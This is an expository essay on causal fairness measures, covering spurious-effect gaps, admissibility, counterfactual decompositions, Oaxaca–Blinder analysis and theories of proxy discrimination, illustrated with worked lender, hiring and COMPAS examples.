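A small change to the district lender's rule shows that equal gaps and equal approval rates are independent. In the table, the "bonus" is an extra chance of approval that the lender gives every member of the first group, while the rest of its rule stays the same.

| Bonus for $x_1$ | Share of $x_1$ in town | Gap at $x_1$ | Gap at $x_0$ | Spurious effect | Total effect | Observed disparity |
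|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 60% | 9.6 | 14.4 | −4.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 9.6 | 14.4 | −4.8 | 14.8 | 10.0 |

With a bonus of 10 points and groups of equal size, the gaps are equal and the whole 10-point disparity is causal. With no bonus, increasing the first group's share of the town from half to 60% leaves the lender's behaviour unchanged and both approval rates at 62%. But the gaps now differ, and the zero disparity is the sum of a total effect of 4.8 points and a spurious effect of the same size in the opposite direction.

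Causal and spurious parts can also cancel under a less peculiar rule. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's hiring examples, a startup chooses accountants by their score on a test. Women do better on it than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones. For historical reasons women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. Women's advantage at a given age exactly offsets the disadvantage of being younger, so men and women have the same distribution of scores and the startup hires them at the same rate.

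Plečko and Bareinboim find that this zero combines an indirect effect of 14 points in women's favour, which comes from their better test performance, and a spurious effect of 14 points against them, which comes from their age. These figures use the counterfactual version of the measures. Calculated from gaps, the spurious and total effects in the same model are about 19 points each, again with opposite signs.

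The startup would also satisfy individual fairness, a common criterion that requires similar people to get similar outcomes. In the example, an outside authority has decided that "similar" means having similar test scores, and the company hires on the score alone. An auditor who checked both the hiring rates and the treatment of similar candidates would find no violation.

Whether there is something to report depends, as they point out, on why women leave the profession. If they move willingly to other work, the cancellation may be acceptable. If something drives them out, it looks much worse. The decomposition can't distinguish these cases, because the same two-headed arrow between gender and age represents both.

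Equal gaps and a zero disparity together imply a total effect of zero, but discrimination is still possible. In another example, women at a company perform better than men, by an amount worth one unit of salary, and an executive with an unconscious bias pays men one unit extra. Every employee earns what they would have earned as a member of the other sex. There are no confounders, so all four conditions hold, but the company still pays men more than women for the same performance.

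### Confounders that offset each other

Reporting the gaps separately would expose the district lender, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because each gap can be zero while confounding paths exist. Take a lender that ignores group membership and approves applications with probability

$$0.4 + 0.4A - 0.2F,$$

where $A$ is 1 for older applicants and $F$ is 1 for people who live in an area prone to flooding. In the first group 60% are older and 70% live in a flood area. In the second group the figures are 40% and 30%.

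Age gives the first group an advantage of 8 percentage points (0.4 × 0.2), and flood risk gives it an equal disadvantage (0.2 × 0.4). Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, and both would still have it if their mixes of age and location were the same. Each gap is therefore zero, whatever the group sizes. But the lender still approves 80% of older people outside the flood areas and 20% of younger people inside them.

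Looking within part of the population does help here, as long as we hold only one confounder fixed. Suppose age and location are independent within each group. Among older applicants, the lender approves 66% of the first group and 74% of the second, and the 8-point difference is entirely spurious. Among applicants in flood areas, the first group's approval rate is 8 points higher than the second's. So if the lender stopped considering flood risk, its spurious effect would go from zero to 8 points.

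A single confounder can do the same if it has more than two values. Suppose the first group is 40% young, 20% middle-aged and 40% old, and the second is 20% young, 60% middle-aged and 20% old. A lender that approves 30% of the young, 50% of the middle-aged and 70% of the old approves half of each group. The first group has a larger share of old applicants, who have the best chances, and of young applicants, who have the worst, and these differences cancel.

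Even a binary confounder can have effects that cancel out if it affects the outcome through more than one path. For example, living in a certain district might raise people's incomes and so their chances of approval, while the lender's penalty for living there lowers those chances by the same amount. Then $b_1$ and $b_0$ are both zero, although two confounding paths run from district to approval.

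### Admissibility

What a measure can prove about the underlying equations depends on a property that Plečko and Bareinboim call admissibility. Let $Q(M)$ be a structural criterion, equal to 1 if a certain kind of path exists in model $M$ and 0 if not, and let $\mu(M)$ be a measure. The measure is admissible for that criterion, within a class of models, if for every model in the class

$$Q(M) = 0 \implies \mu(M) = 0.$$

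Plečko and Bareinboim show that each gap is admissible for the structural spurious criterion, meaning that it is zero when there is no path. The spurious effect is also admissible because it is the difference between two such gaps. A nonzero value therefore proves that a path exists, but a zero value does not rule one out.

The observed disparity is not admissible for direct, indirect or spurious paths, because it can be nonzero when any one kind is absent if another kind produces a difference. Both Berkeley models, for example, have a disparity of 14 points but no spurious path.

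Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap for White defendants in the COMPAS risk scores, so under the assumed causal diagram some confounding path must link race to the prediction. Plečko and Bareinboim also checked the first part of that path, the link between race and the confounders, by testing whether race is independent of age and of sex in the COMPAS data. They rejected independence in both cases, with p-values below 0.001.

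*Fair Enough?* (2023), a critical survey of fairness requirements for algorithms, states the principle that with a nonzero value, "we can be sure that some discrimination is at play". This is too strong for spurious effects, for two reasons. First, a nonzero value may reflect a path through age, and whether relying on that path is discrimination is a separate question. Second, the proof holds for the true gap, but an analyst has only a gap calculated from an assumed diagram.

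Suppose someone treats department as a confounder when analysing the Berkeley model in which admission depends only on department. Across all applicants, 60% choose the sciences, so the adjustment formula gives an admission rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 52% for both sexes. The observed rates are 59% for men and 45% for women, which differ from the adjusted rate by +7 and −7 points. The calculated spurious effect is therefore 14 points, even though the model has no confounding path. A nonzero result is evidence of a confounding path only if the assumed causal diagram is correct.

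Admissibility is also a weak property by itself, since a measure that always equals zero is admissible but never detects anything. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore compare admissible measures by their power. *Fair Enough?* explains that coarser measures leave more room for effects to average out. One measure is more powerful than another if, in every model, a zero value of the first implies a zero value of the second. The larger of the two gaps in absolute size is therefore more powerful than the spurious effect. If the larger gap is zero, both gaps are zero and therefore equal, so the spurious effect is zero too. The converse fails for the district lender, whose spurious effect is zero although the larger gap is 12 points. This measure still fails to detect the lender with the offsetting age and flood terms.

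A spurious effect of zero can come from cancellation, but exact cancellation requires a coincidence. The district lender's spurious effect went from 0 to −4.8 points when one group grew from 50% to 60% of the town, and if someone picked the numbers in such a rule at random, the gaps would almost never be exactly equal. Near cancellation is much more common, and in a sample of ordinary size it looks the same as exact cancellation. Cancellation also can't be dismissed as an unlikely coincidence when someone has chosen the model for its score. A developer who tries a hundred candidate models and keeps the one with the spurious effect closest to zero may have found a model with no confounding path, but may just as easily have found one in which the paths happen to cancel.

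## The counterfactual version of the spurious effect

Each gap compares one group with the whole population, which includes that group. We can also compare the two groups with each other after giving everyone the same attribute value. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, defined a measure that does this, the counterfactual spurious effect (Ctf-SE). If everyone gets the value $x_1$, it is

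$$P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0) - P(y_{x_1} \mid x_1).$$

The condition after the bar specifies the group of people, and the subscript specifies the attribute value we imagine them having. The first term is therefore the approval rate that members of the second group would have if they belonged to the first. Their age and neighbourhood stay the same, but anything group membership affects, such as income, changes accordingly. The second term is the first group's observed approval rate $P(y \mid x_1)$, because its members already have the value $x_1$. A negative result means the second group would have a lower approval rate than the first even with the first group's attribute value.

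For the lender with two neighbourhoods, the first term is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45, because 30% of the second group live in a good neighbourhood. The second term is 0.70, so the counterfactual spurious effect is −0.25. This is the same size as the spurious effect we calculated from the gaps, and the sign differs only because the formula puts the second group first.

*Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) applies the measure with ADHD status as the attribute. Suppose diagnosis rates vary with socioeconomic status, which also affects results in science and mathematics. Pupils with and without ADHD would then have different results even if they were treated identically, because their backgrounds differ.

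Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, illustrate the measure with a table of twelve job candidates. The employer hires three of the six women and four of the six men, but would have hired five of the women had they been men. The counterfactual spurious effect is 5/6 − 4/6 = 1/6 in the women's favour, although the observed disparity is 1/6 against them. (Their causal diagram has no confounder, so this spurious effect can only be a chance difference between two very small groups.)

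### The causal explanation formula

Zhang and Bareinboim also defined counterfactual direct and indirect effects, which together with the spurious effect account for the whole observed disparity. We can show this by starting with the second group as it is and changing one thing at a time until we reach the first group. Let $W_{x_0}$ denote the values that mediators take when the attribute is $x_0$.

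| Step | Rate | Lender with two neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| The second group as it is | $P(y \mid x_0)$ | 35% |
| The lender reacts to them as members of the first group, but their mediators stay the same | $P(y_{x_1, W_{x_0}} \mid x_0)$ | 45% |
| Their mediators change too | $P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0)$ | 45% |
| The first group's members take their place | $P(y \mid x_1)$ | 70% |

The first change is the direct effect (10 points), the second is the indirect effect (zero, because this lender's model has no mediators), and the third is the spurious part (25 points). Zhang and Bareinboim call the resulting identity the causal explanation formula:

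$$\text{observed disparity} = \text{Ctf-DE} - \text{Ctf-IE} - \text{Ctf-SE}.$$

Ctf-DE and Ctf-IE are the counterfactual direct and indirect effects for members of the second group. The last two terms have minus signs because they are defined from $x_1$ to $x_0$, the opposite direction to the table. Ctf-SE is the measure defined above, so the lender's figures give 10 − 0 − (−25) = 35.

A second version of the formula starts from the first group and changes its members' attribute value to $x_0$. Its spurious term is $P(y_{x_0} \mid x_1) - P(y \mid x_0)$, which is 0.60 − 0.35 = +0.25 for this lender. Both versions hold for any form of the equations. In a linear model, they give the same three contributions, which add up. In other models, the contributions can depend on the starting group.

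### What the simulations tested

In Zhang and Bareinboim's first simulation, a company hires everyone with a high level of education and no one else. In this invented society, all non-believers and no religious believers have a high level of education, so the company hires every non-believer and no believers. The observed disparity is −1, the direct and indirect effects are zero, the total effect is −0.014, and the counterfactual spurious effect is −1. Zhang and Bareinboim present the disparity as one that earlier measures could not explain, but subtracting the total effect from it gives −0.986, which is close to the counterfactual spurious effect.

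The 5,000 simulated records also could not establish the value of −1 alone, because estimating it requires the hiring rate of non-believers with little education, and the simulated society has no such people. The value follows from the model's equations.

In the second simulation, the direct and indirect effects are both about −0.8, but the observed disparity is about zero (0.0088) because the formula subtracts one effect from the other. This is another case of discrimination behind a disparity of zero. The spurious effect is also about zero (0.009), even though a hidden factor that determines the attribute also affects the outcome, both through the confounder and separately. These two influences cancel exactly. Like the gaps, the counterfactual measure is admissible but can miss a confounding path.

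In the third simulation, the outcome depends on whether a person's score passes a threshold. At a threshold setting of zero, the disparity is 35.2 points, of which 23.1 are spurious, 4.6 indirect and 7.5 direct. (The paper prints the spurious and indirect figures in swapped order, but its later results show which is which.) The spurious part is the largest at every setting tested. The paper then compares three policies, each of which disables one kind of path, by deleting that path's term from the formula. Disabling the spurious path leaves a disparity of 12.1 points, compared with 27.7 for the direct path and 30.6 for the indirect one.

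They also use the formula to say when affirmative action is "narrowly tailored", a requirement in American law. If a policy can change only the direct effect, they require it to offset the indirect and spurious parts without exceeding them. The lender with two neighbourhoods could therefore favour the second group by up to 25 points. It actually favours the first group by 10 points, which adds to the disparity.

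### Where the two measures disagree

The lender that rewards people for staying in their own district has a spurious effect of zero but a counterfactual spurious effect of −24 points. Only 20% of the second group live in the north, so under the first group's rule their approval rate would be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%, compared with 62% for the first group.

The counterfactual measure applies one rule to both groups and compares how favorable their locations are under that rule. The first group's rule favors people who live in the north, where most of the first group live. The second group's rule favors people who live in the south, and under it the figures would be 38% for the first group and 62% for the second. Each group has the advantage under its own rule, and these advantages cancel because the spurious effect averages over the two rules.

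### The link between them for two groups

With two groups, there is an exact relation between each gap and a counterfactual contrast. Let $x'$ be the other attribute value, and write $P(y_x)$ for $P(y \mid do(x))$. The interventional rate is an average over the members of both groups:

$$P(y_x) = P(x)\,P(y_x \mid x) + P(x')\,P(y_x \mid x').$$

Subtract this from $P(y \mid x)$, which equals $P(y_x \mid x)$. Since $1 - P(x) = P(x')$, the result is

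$$\text{gap at } x = P(x')\,[P(y_x \mid x) - P(y_x \mid x')].$$

The gap is the other group's share of the population times a counterfactual contrast. We derived a version of this formula earlier from the standard fairness model, but the derivation here doesn't use that model, so the formula also holds when there are hidden confounders.

Subtracting the gap at $x_0$ from the gap at $x_1$ gives

$$
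\begin{aligned}
SE ={}& P(x_0)\,[P(y_{x_1} \mid x_1) - P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0)] \\
&+ P(x_1)\,[P(y_{x_0} \mid x_1) - P(y_{x_0} \mid x_0)].
\end{aligned}
$$

The spurious effect is thus a weighted average of two contrasts between the first group's members and the second's. In one, everyone is assigned the value $x_1$, and in the other, everyone is assigned $x_0$. For the district lender, the contrasts are +24 and −24 points and the groups are the same size, so the spurious effect is zero. If both groups have members, each gap is zero exactly when its contrast is zero.

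The contrasts don't depend on group sizes. In the earlier variant of the neighbourhood lender, where a good neighbourhood raises approval by 50 points in the first group and 30 in the second, the contrasts are 25 and 15 points whatever the sizes of the groups. The spurious effect varied with group size only because its weights did. The two contrasts are therefore better than the spurious effect for comparing branches of a bank.

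### Three groups and the claim of greater power

With more than two groups, the gap at $x$ is a sum of contrasts with each of the other groups, weighted by their shares:

$$\text{gap at } x = \sum_{x' \neq x} P(x')\,[P(y_x \mid x) - P(y_x \mid x')].$$

The terms of this sum can cancel. Suppose there are three groups of equal size, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose approval rates would be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 if everyone had the value $a$. The interventional rate is their average, 0.5, which is also group $a$'s observed rate, so the gap at $a$ is zero. The contrasts with $b$ and $c$ are still −0.2 and +0.2.

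All three gaps can be zero in this way at once. Suppose 60% of each group lives in its own home district and 20% lives in each of the other two. A lender approves half of the people who live in their group's home district. It also approves every member of $a$ who lives in $b$'s district, every member of $b$ in $c$'s and every member of $c$ in $a$'s, and it refuses everyone else. Each group's approval rate is 50%, and would stay at 50% if the group were spread evenly over the districts. Yet if the lender applied any one group's rule to all three groups, one of the other two would have a rate of 70% and the other a rate of 30%.

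Plečko and Bareinboim call the counterfactual measure the $x$-specific spurious effect. They state in a theorem that it is "more powerful" than the gap, meaning that the gap is zero whenever the counterfactual measure is. Under their definition, two measures that are zero in exactly the same cases each count as more powerful than the other. The gap and the counterfactual measure are related in this way when there are two groups. Plečko and Bareinboim also state in an appendix lemma that the two criteria are equivalent, but their proof assumes only two groups without saying so. With three or more groups, the equivalence fails, as the three-district lender example shows, and the counterfactual measure is strictly more powerful.

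These comparisons require checking the contrast for every attribute value. Suppose the neighbourhood lender approved 60% of the first group wherever they lived and kept its rule for the second. If everyone had the value $x_1$, the lender would approve 60% of each group, so that contrast would be zero. The other contrast would still be 25 points and the spurious effect 15 points, and an analyst who calculated only the first contrast would miss both.

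Even with two groups, focusing on one can reveal more about direct effects. In the startup example, the average direct effect of gender is zero, but Plečko and Bareinboim find that women are 3.6 percentage points less likely to be hired than they would be as men, because most of the female applicants are young.

### What each measure requires

A gap combines an observed rate with an interventional one, whereas the counterfactual measure depends on how members of one group would have fared with another group's attribute value, which no one observes. Even an experiment that assigned the attribute at random would not directly show this, because it would not record which group each person would otherwise have belonged to. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore say that the counterfactual measure needs substantively stronger assumptions.

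With two groups, however, anyone who knows the group shares and can compute a gap can also compute the corresponding contrast. Rearranging the equation for the interventional rate gives

$$P(y_{x_1} \mid x_0) = \frac{P(y_{x_1}) - P(x_1)\,P(y \mid x_1)}{P(x_0)}.$$

For the lender, this is (0.60 − 0.6 × 0.70) / 0.4 = 0.45, the same rate we found from the neighbourhoods.

With three groups, the same calculation gives only an average over the other two, so it can't distinguish rates of 0.7 and 0.3 from two rates of 0.5. Separating them requires a further assumption, such as the standard fairness model's assumption that, among people with the same confounders, members of different groups would have the same outcome rate if they had the same attribute value. When the assumptions don't determine the counterfactual rates, it may still be possible to bound them, as *Partial Identification Approach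 to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does for the terms of the explanation formula.

### The explained part of an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Labour economists have split group differences in a similar way since the 1970s. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition divides a wage gap into an explained part, due to differences in characteristics such as experience, and an unexplained part. In its linear form, the explained part is the group difference in average characteristics times a set of reference coefficients, which measure how much each characteristic is worth. *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models* notes that people usually attribute the unexplained part to discrimination, although it also includes effects of differences in unobserved variables.

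If the only characteristics are the confounders, and the reference coefficients are those of the first group, the explained part in the lender's case is

$$\sum_z P(y \mid x_1, z)\,[P(z \mid x_1) - P(z \mid x_0)].$$

Under the standard fairness model, the explained part of the disparity is the counterfactual contrast at $x_1$ when the analysis adjusts only for confounders. This no longer holds when the analysis also includes mediators. For example, a wage study that controls for occupation counts any effect of gender on occupation in the explained part, along with the spurious effect.

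The explained part can also be interpreted causally without changing anyone's race or gender. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) considers interventions that set the distribution of the explanatory variables. In the lender's case, such an intervention would give the two groups the same mix of neighbourhoods, which a housing policy could attempt.

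Economists have proposed several reference coefficients, and *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists the main ones. The table applies them to the lender for whom a good neighbourhood adds 50 points in the first group and 30 in the second. The first group makes up 60% of applicants, and the observed disparity is 41 points.

| Reference coefficient | Value of a good neighbourhood | Explained part |
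|---|---|---|
| The first group's | 50 | 25 |
| The second group's | 30 | 15 |
| Simple average (Reimers) | 40 | 20 |
| Each group's coefficient weighted by its own share (Cotton) | 42 | 21 |
| Each group's coefficient weighted by the other group's share | 38 | 19 |
| One regression for both groups together (Neumark) | 51 | 25.5 |

The row with the other group's share gives the spurious effect, and its weights are the reverse of Cotton's. With these weights, the unexplained part is the total effect, 22 points. The joint regression ignores group membership, so it attributes part of the lender's preference for the first group to neighbourhood, and gives a good neighbourhood a higher value than it has in either group. *Decomposition methods* (Giesecke and Jann) describes this as omitted variable bias, which moves some of the unexplained difference into the explained part.

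The choice of baseline can matter even more. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that changing the reference group can reverse the sign of either part of the decomposition. For the district lender, residence favours the first group by 24 points under that group's rule and the second group by 24 points under the second group's rule. Averaging the two results would give zero and hide the reversal.

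The decomposition in Zhang and Bareinboim's third simulation also depends on the baseline. They start from group $x_1$ and find a spurious part of 23.1 points. Starting from group $x_0$ gives a spurious part of 17.3 points, with 12.2 direct and 5.7 indirect. Disabling the spurious path would then leave a disparity of 17.9 points instead of 12.1. The 12.1 figure assumes that both groups end up with group $x_1$'s confounders, and the 17.9 figure assumes that both end up with group $x_0$'s.

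If a lender plans to apply one group's rule to everyone, that rule is the natural baseline. The lender in the table would still have a disparity of 25 points if it applied the first group's rule to all applicants, and 15 points if it applied the second group's.

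## Which proxies the measure registers and whether relying on them is unfair

A lender that never asks about race can still treat the races differently by using zip codes, first names or musical tastes. These are proxies, because they carry information about race. The spurious effect includes the disparity from only some proxies, depending on how each one came to carry that information.

The spurious effect leaves out veteran status, for example, when the attribute is sex. Massachusetts used to give veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs. When the US Supreme Court ruled on this preference in 1979, 97.7% of veterans were men (Hellman, 2025, *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*). Most military posts were closed to women, so an intervention that set a person's sex would also change their chance of being a veteran. The observed and interventional hiring rates both include this influence,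 so the resulting disparity is an indirect effect.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives an example of the other kind. An employer who wants staff with low healthcare costs might favour applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts, as Walmart did. Both traits result from good health, and neither causes the other. If we treat healthcare costs as the attribute, intervening on them does not change the willingness to gather carts. The intervention therefore removes the association between the two, so the disparity is spurious.

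### Intervening on the proxy

We can also leave the attribute alone and intervene on the proxy. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy as any descendant of the attribute in the causal diagram that the analyst chooses to label as one. They have in mind observable things like a person's name or the language they speak at home, which correlate with the attribute but should not affect the prediction. (Tschantz uses the shopping carts as an objection to this definition, since a proxy need not be a descendant.) A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy $Q$ if

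$$P(\hat{y} \mid do(q)) = P(\hat{y} \mid do(q')) \quad \text{for all } q, q'.$$

Part of their motivation is practical, because it is hard to say what an intervention on someone's race would be, but easy to change the name on a job application.

This criterion and the spurious effect measure different things. In the example with two neighbourhoods, the lender adds 50 points to an applicant's chances for living in a good neighbourhood and 10 for belonging to the first group. Across the rows of the table, this rule stays the same and only the relation between neighbourhood and group changes. In the last row, both groups have the same mix of neighbourhoods.

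| Relation between neighbourhood and group | Spurious effect | Indirect effect | Effect of intervening on neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated through shared history | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Group affects where people live | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Intervening on neighbourhood shows how much the lender's decision depends on it, and this dependence is the same in every row. The spurious effect also depends on whether and why neighbourhood is associated with group.

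Removing a proxy's influence can require giving the model access to it. Suppose an employer uses a written test, and speaking another language at home lowers the score by 10 points. Hiding the language from the model does not help, because its influence is already in the score. Let $L$ be 1 for people who speak another language at home, let $T$ be the test score, and let

$$L \leftarrow aX + U_L, \qquad T \leftarrow cX + bL + U_T, \qquad \hat{Y} \leftarrow sL + tT.$$

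(The equation for $L$ is a simplification, since $L$ has only two values.) After an intervention that sets $L$ to $l$, the prediction is $(s + tb)\,l + t(cX + U_T)$. This prediction doesn't depend on $l$ if $s = -tb$, which gives $\hat{Y} = t(T - bL)$. With $b = -10$, the model adds the lost 10 points back to the score.

Group membership can still affect the prediction through the $cX$ term. What Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint allows this, because it accepts any influence of the attribute that doesn't pass through a proxy. Their sceptical viewpoint treats every directed path from the attribute to the prediction as a problem unless it passes through a "resolving variable", such as department choice at Berkeley, whose influence the analyst accepts. But even if there are no resolving variables, the sceptical criterion rules out only directed paths, and Kilbertus and colleagues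 point out that the attribute and the prediction can still be statistically dependent. A predictor can therefore meet this criterion and have a spurious effect of any size.

### Neighbourhood as confounder or mediator

Redlining is the practice of refusing loans or services to people because of where they live, often in areas with many minority residents. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) mentions a more recent case, Amazon's free same-day delivery, which left out predominantly Black zip codes in some cities when it was introduced. Whether such a disparity is spurious or indirect depends on whether race affects where people live.

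It is natural to treat a ten-year-old's neighbourhood as a confounder. The child's address depends on the parents' income and on which landlords would rent to them, and has little to do with the child's own race. Race and address are correlated because both come from the parents. But a landlord may turn away an adult looking for a flat because of their race. Neighbourhood is then a mediator, and the lender's 25 points move from the spurious effect to the indirect effect.

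Most adults' addresses reflect both processes. An analyst who has each person's childhood and current addresses can treat the childhood neighbourhood as a confounder and the current one as a mediator. Disparity that starts with the childhood neighbourhood is then spurious, even if it operates through where people live later. Disparity that arises because race affected a later move is indirect.

The answer also depends on what $X$ stands for. If $X$ is the applicant's own race, the parents' race is a separate variable. If $X$ is something broader, like descent from a group that the law once kept out of certain districts, even the childhood neighbourhood is partly an effect of $X$.

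### How an attribute and a proxy become associated without causation

Plečko and Bareinboim mention China's one-child policy, which mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards boys. A lender that preferred urban applicants would therefore approve men more often, even if men were no more likely than women to move to a city. The policy is a historical cause of both the sex ratio and how it varies by place. Residential segregation by religion or race is similar, and it can outlast the rules that created it because children inherit houses and moving is expensive.

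An association can also arise from the way people enter a dataset. Suppose a town has two groups, and half of each group is older. A lender approves 80% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones, regardless of group. Half of its applicants from the first group are older, as in the town. It reaches the second group mainly through a newspaper that few young people read, so 80% of its applicants from that group are older. The approval rates are 65% for the first group and 74% for the second. The whole 9-point difference is spurious, and it comes from an association between group and age that does not exist in the town.

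Something similar could happen with COMPAS, because its data cover only people who entered the criminal justice system. If police arrest young people more readily in one racial group than in another, race and age can be associated among defendants even if they are not associated among residents.

Tschantz notes that selection can also hide an association, and that people then argue about whether a proxy is real or an artefact of the sample. Even without biased samples, whether a variable is a proxy can depend on the population. In one of his examples, a variable is unrelated to the sensitive attribute worldwide, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and strongly related in Atlanta. A company markets a hiring tool that uses this variable worldwide, but most of its users are in Atlanta. For a fairness audit, the relevant population is usually the people about whom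 the tool makes decisions. In the newspaper example, those people are the applicants, and the 9-point disparity among them is real.

### Theories of what makes a variable a proxy

Tschantz compares the definitions of proxy discrimination in the literature and concludes that no set of conditions is clearly necessary and sufficient. He lists elements that each strengthen the case for calling something proxy discrimination. One is capacity, meaning how well the variable can recreate the attribute, and another is whether the model uses the variable. Capacity and use roughly match the two components of a gap, the attribute's association with a confounder and the confounder's influence on the outcome. He also asks whether using the proxy produces a disparity in the final decisions.

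Hellman groups existing theories by what connects the proxy to the protected trait:

- On statistical theories, the connection is a correlation of some kind. For the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, a variable is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait.
- On historical theories, past discrimination or injustice must explain the connection.
- On the intentional theory, which she finds in US constitutional law, someone must have chosen the variable in order to select people with the protected trait.

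These theories classify her examples very differently. In one example, a life insurer's algorithm uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it reveals genetic risk, so it is a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's theory, but probably not on a historical one. In another, a bank's algorithm uses zip codes but no data on race, and turns away many Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code is a proxy on the historical theory, because past discrimination plausibly explains why it correlates with race. It isn't a proxy on Prince and Schwarcz's theory, because it also predicts repayment through wealth and income. Neither variable is a proxy on the intentional theory.

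The spurious effect does not fit any of these theories exactly. It does not depend on intentions, and it counts an association due to past injustice the same as one due to birth rates. Unlike the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's version of the historical theory, it also requires that the attribute and the proxy still be associated today.

Hellman thinks each theory describes a way people use the word "proxy", and that we want to know when to treat a decision based on the proxy as if it were based on the protected trait. If she is right, calling neighbourhood a proxy in the descriptive sense does not determine whether relying on it is fair.

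### An argument that spurious disparity is unfair

A moral argument against spurious disparity could go like this:

1. The proxy tracks group membership.
2. This link reflects circumstances for which the group's members should not have to answer.
3. The decision passes the disadvantages of these circumstances on to them.
4. Nothing about the task justifies doing so.

The first premise may be true of too many variables. Many correlate at least weakly with race, and Tschantz warns that a strict ban on proxies would disallow almost all classification. Tracking race can also be irrelevant. A test for the sickle haemoglobin allele correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia is using it as a proxy for race. These are good reasons not to rest the argument on the first premise alone. They weaken the argument as a whole less, because the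 fourth premise excludes the sickle cell test and a weak association usually produces only a small spurious effect.

One problem with the second premise is that the link may come from choices people were happy to make, as when female accountants leave for other professions. A harder problem is that the disadvantage also falls on people outside the group. A White applicant from a redlined neighbourhood faces the same penalty as a Black applicant from next door. If judging people by their address is unfair, it is unfair to both applicants, and the complaint no longer seems to be about race.

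The historical theory suggests that if earlier lenders and officials confined Black families to certain areas because of their race, penalising those areas now extends a wrong done to those families. The White neighbour can object to the use of addresses, but not on this ground. This seems a good reply for redlining, but it gives no reason to object to an age difference that comes from birth rates.

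The lender can answer the third premise by saying that it didn't create the neighbourhoods and only responds to the risks it finds. Some theories of discrimination support this defence. One is what Hellman, following the philosopher Lily Hu, calls the reasons view, which holds that people discriminate by race only if race is among their own reasons for acting. The legal scholars Alexander and Cole, whose work Tschantz discusses, also hesitate to condemn the hidden, rational use of a proxy. They think the law forbids rational discrimination partly because using race openly reinforces negative attitudes, which hidden use does not do.

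The test under the rival causes view is whether race caused the treatment. This is attractive for unconscious bias, where an employer underrates a Black candidate without realising it. But if the protected attribute has to cause the proxy, as it does in Hellman's main examples, the test is of little help with spurious disparity, because on a purely spurious path the attribute does not cause the outcome. A better reply is based on outcomes. Prince and Schwarcz, and Feldman and colleagues, point out that proxies can lead to the very outcomes an anti-discrimination rule was meant to prevent. Someone who cares about those outcomes has a reason to object whether or not the attribute caused them.

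(The third premise also assumes that there is a decision. In the Australian intensive care data, the outcome is death, and older patients die more often. The spurious effect there does not show that anyone passed a disadvantage on.)

### Business necessity and the case of age

Most disputes about the fourth premise concern business necessity, the defence that an employer or lender needs the practice that causes the disparity. Neighbourhood helps to predict repayment. If that were enough to establish necessity, the defence would cover most uses of proxies in machine learning, since standard algorithms mainly use variables that improve their predictions. Tschantz describes the legal defence as so diluted that it includes almost anything that furthers a business's goals.

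Westreich and Grimmelmann, whom he cites, would make the defence harder to use by requiring an employer to explain how the factors in its model do more than stand in for race. If it could not, they think a court should assume that it is in effect using race. It would also be hard to argue that the lender needs the address if it could predict repayment almost as well from an applicant's own payment history, with a smaller spurious effect.

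Age in recidivism scores is a harder case. Younger people are more likely to reoffend, and the White defendants in the Broward County data are older on average than the others, so a score that uses age will tend to rate White defendants as lower risk. A court deciding whether to detain someone before trial has a legitimate interest in an accurate prediction. Age also differs from neighbourhood because a penalty for being young applies to people of every race for the same few years, while someone can spend a whole life in a redlined area.

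Relying on age may still be unfair, because nobody chooses their age and courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency. The data also record arrests or convictions, which are imperfect measures of crime. If police watch young Black men more closely than other people, age partly predicts police attention. The necessity defence is fairly strong for a short detention meant to prevent further crime, but weaker for the length of a sentence, which is supposed to depend on what the person has done.

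The argument therefore has to be made separately for each confounder and decision. It is convincing for a lender that judges people by their address in a city with a history of redlining. For age in risk scores, the second and fourth premises are open to doubt. COMPAS's spurious effect combines age with sex, so we can learn little from its size about how much of the disparity is unfair.

### Counterfactual fairness

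Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute had been different. In the earlier notation, this means $y_{x_1}(u) = y_{x_0}(u)$ for every person $u$. Suppose the lender with two neighbourhoods stops favouring the first group and considers only the address. Changing an applicant's group then changes neither the address nor the decision, so the lender is counterfactually fair, but the 25-point spurious disparity remains.

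Kusner and colleagues answer that the analyst has treated too few attributes as protected. They expect the set of protected attributes to be closed under ancestry, so if race is protected and a mother's race is a cause of race, the mother's race should be protected too. This changes the result for redlining if the mother's race affected where the family could live. The neighbourhood disparity is spurious when only the applicant's race is protected, but once the mother's race is also protected, the disparity is an effect of the protected attributes and the lender is no longer counterfactually fair.

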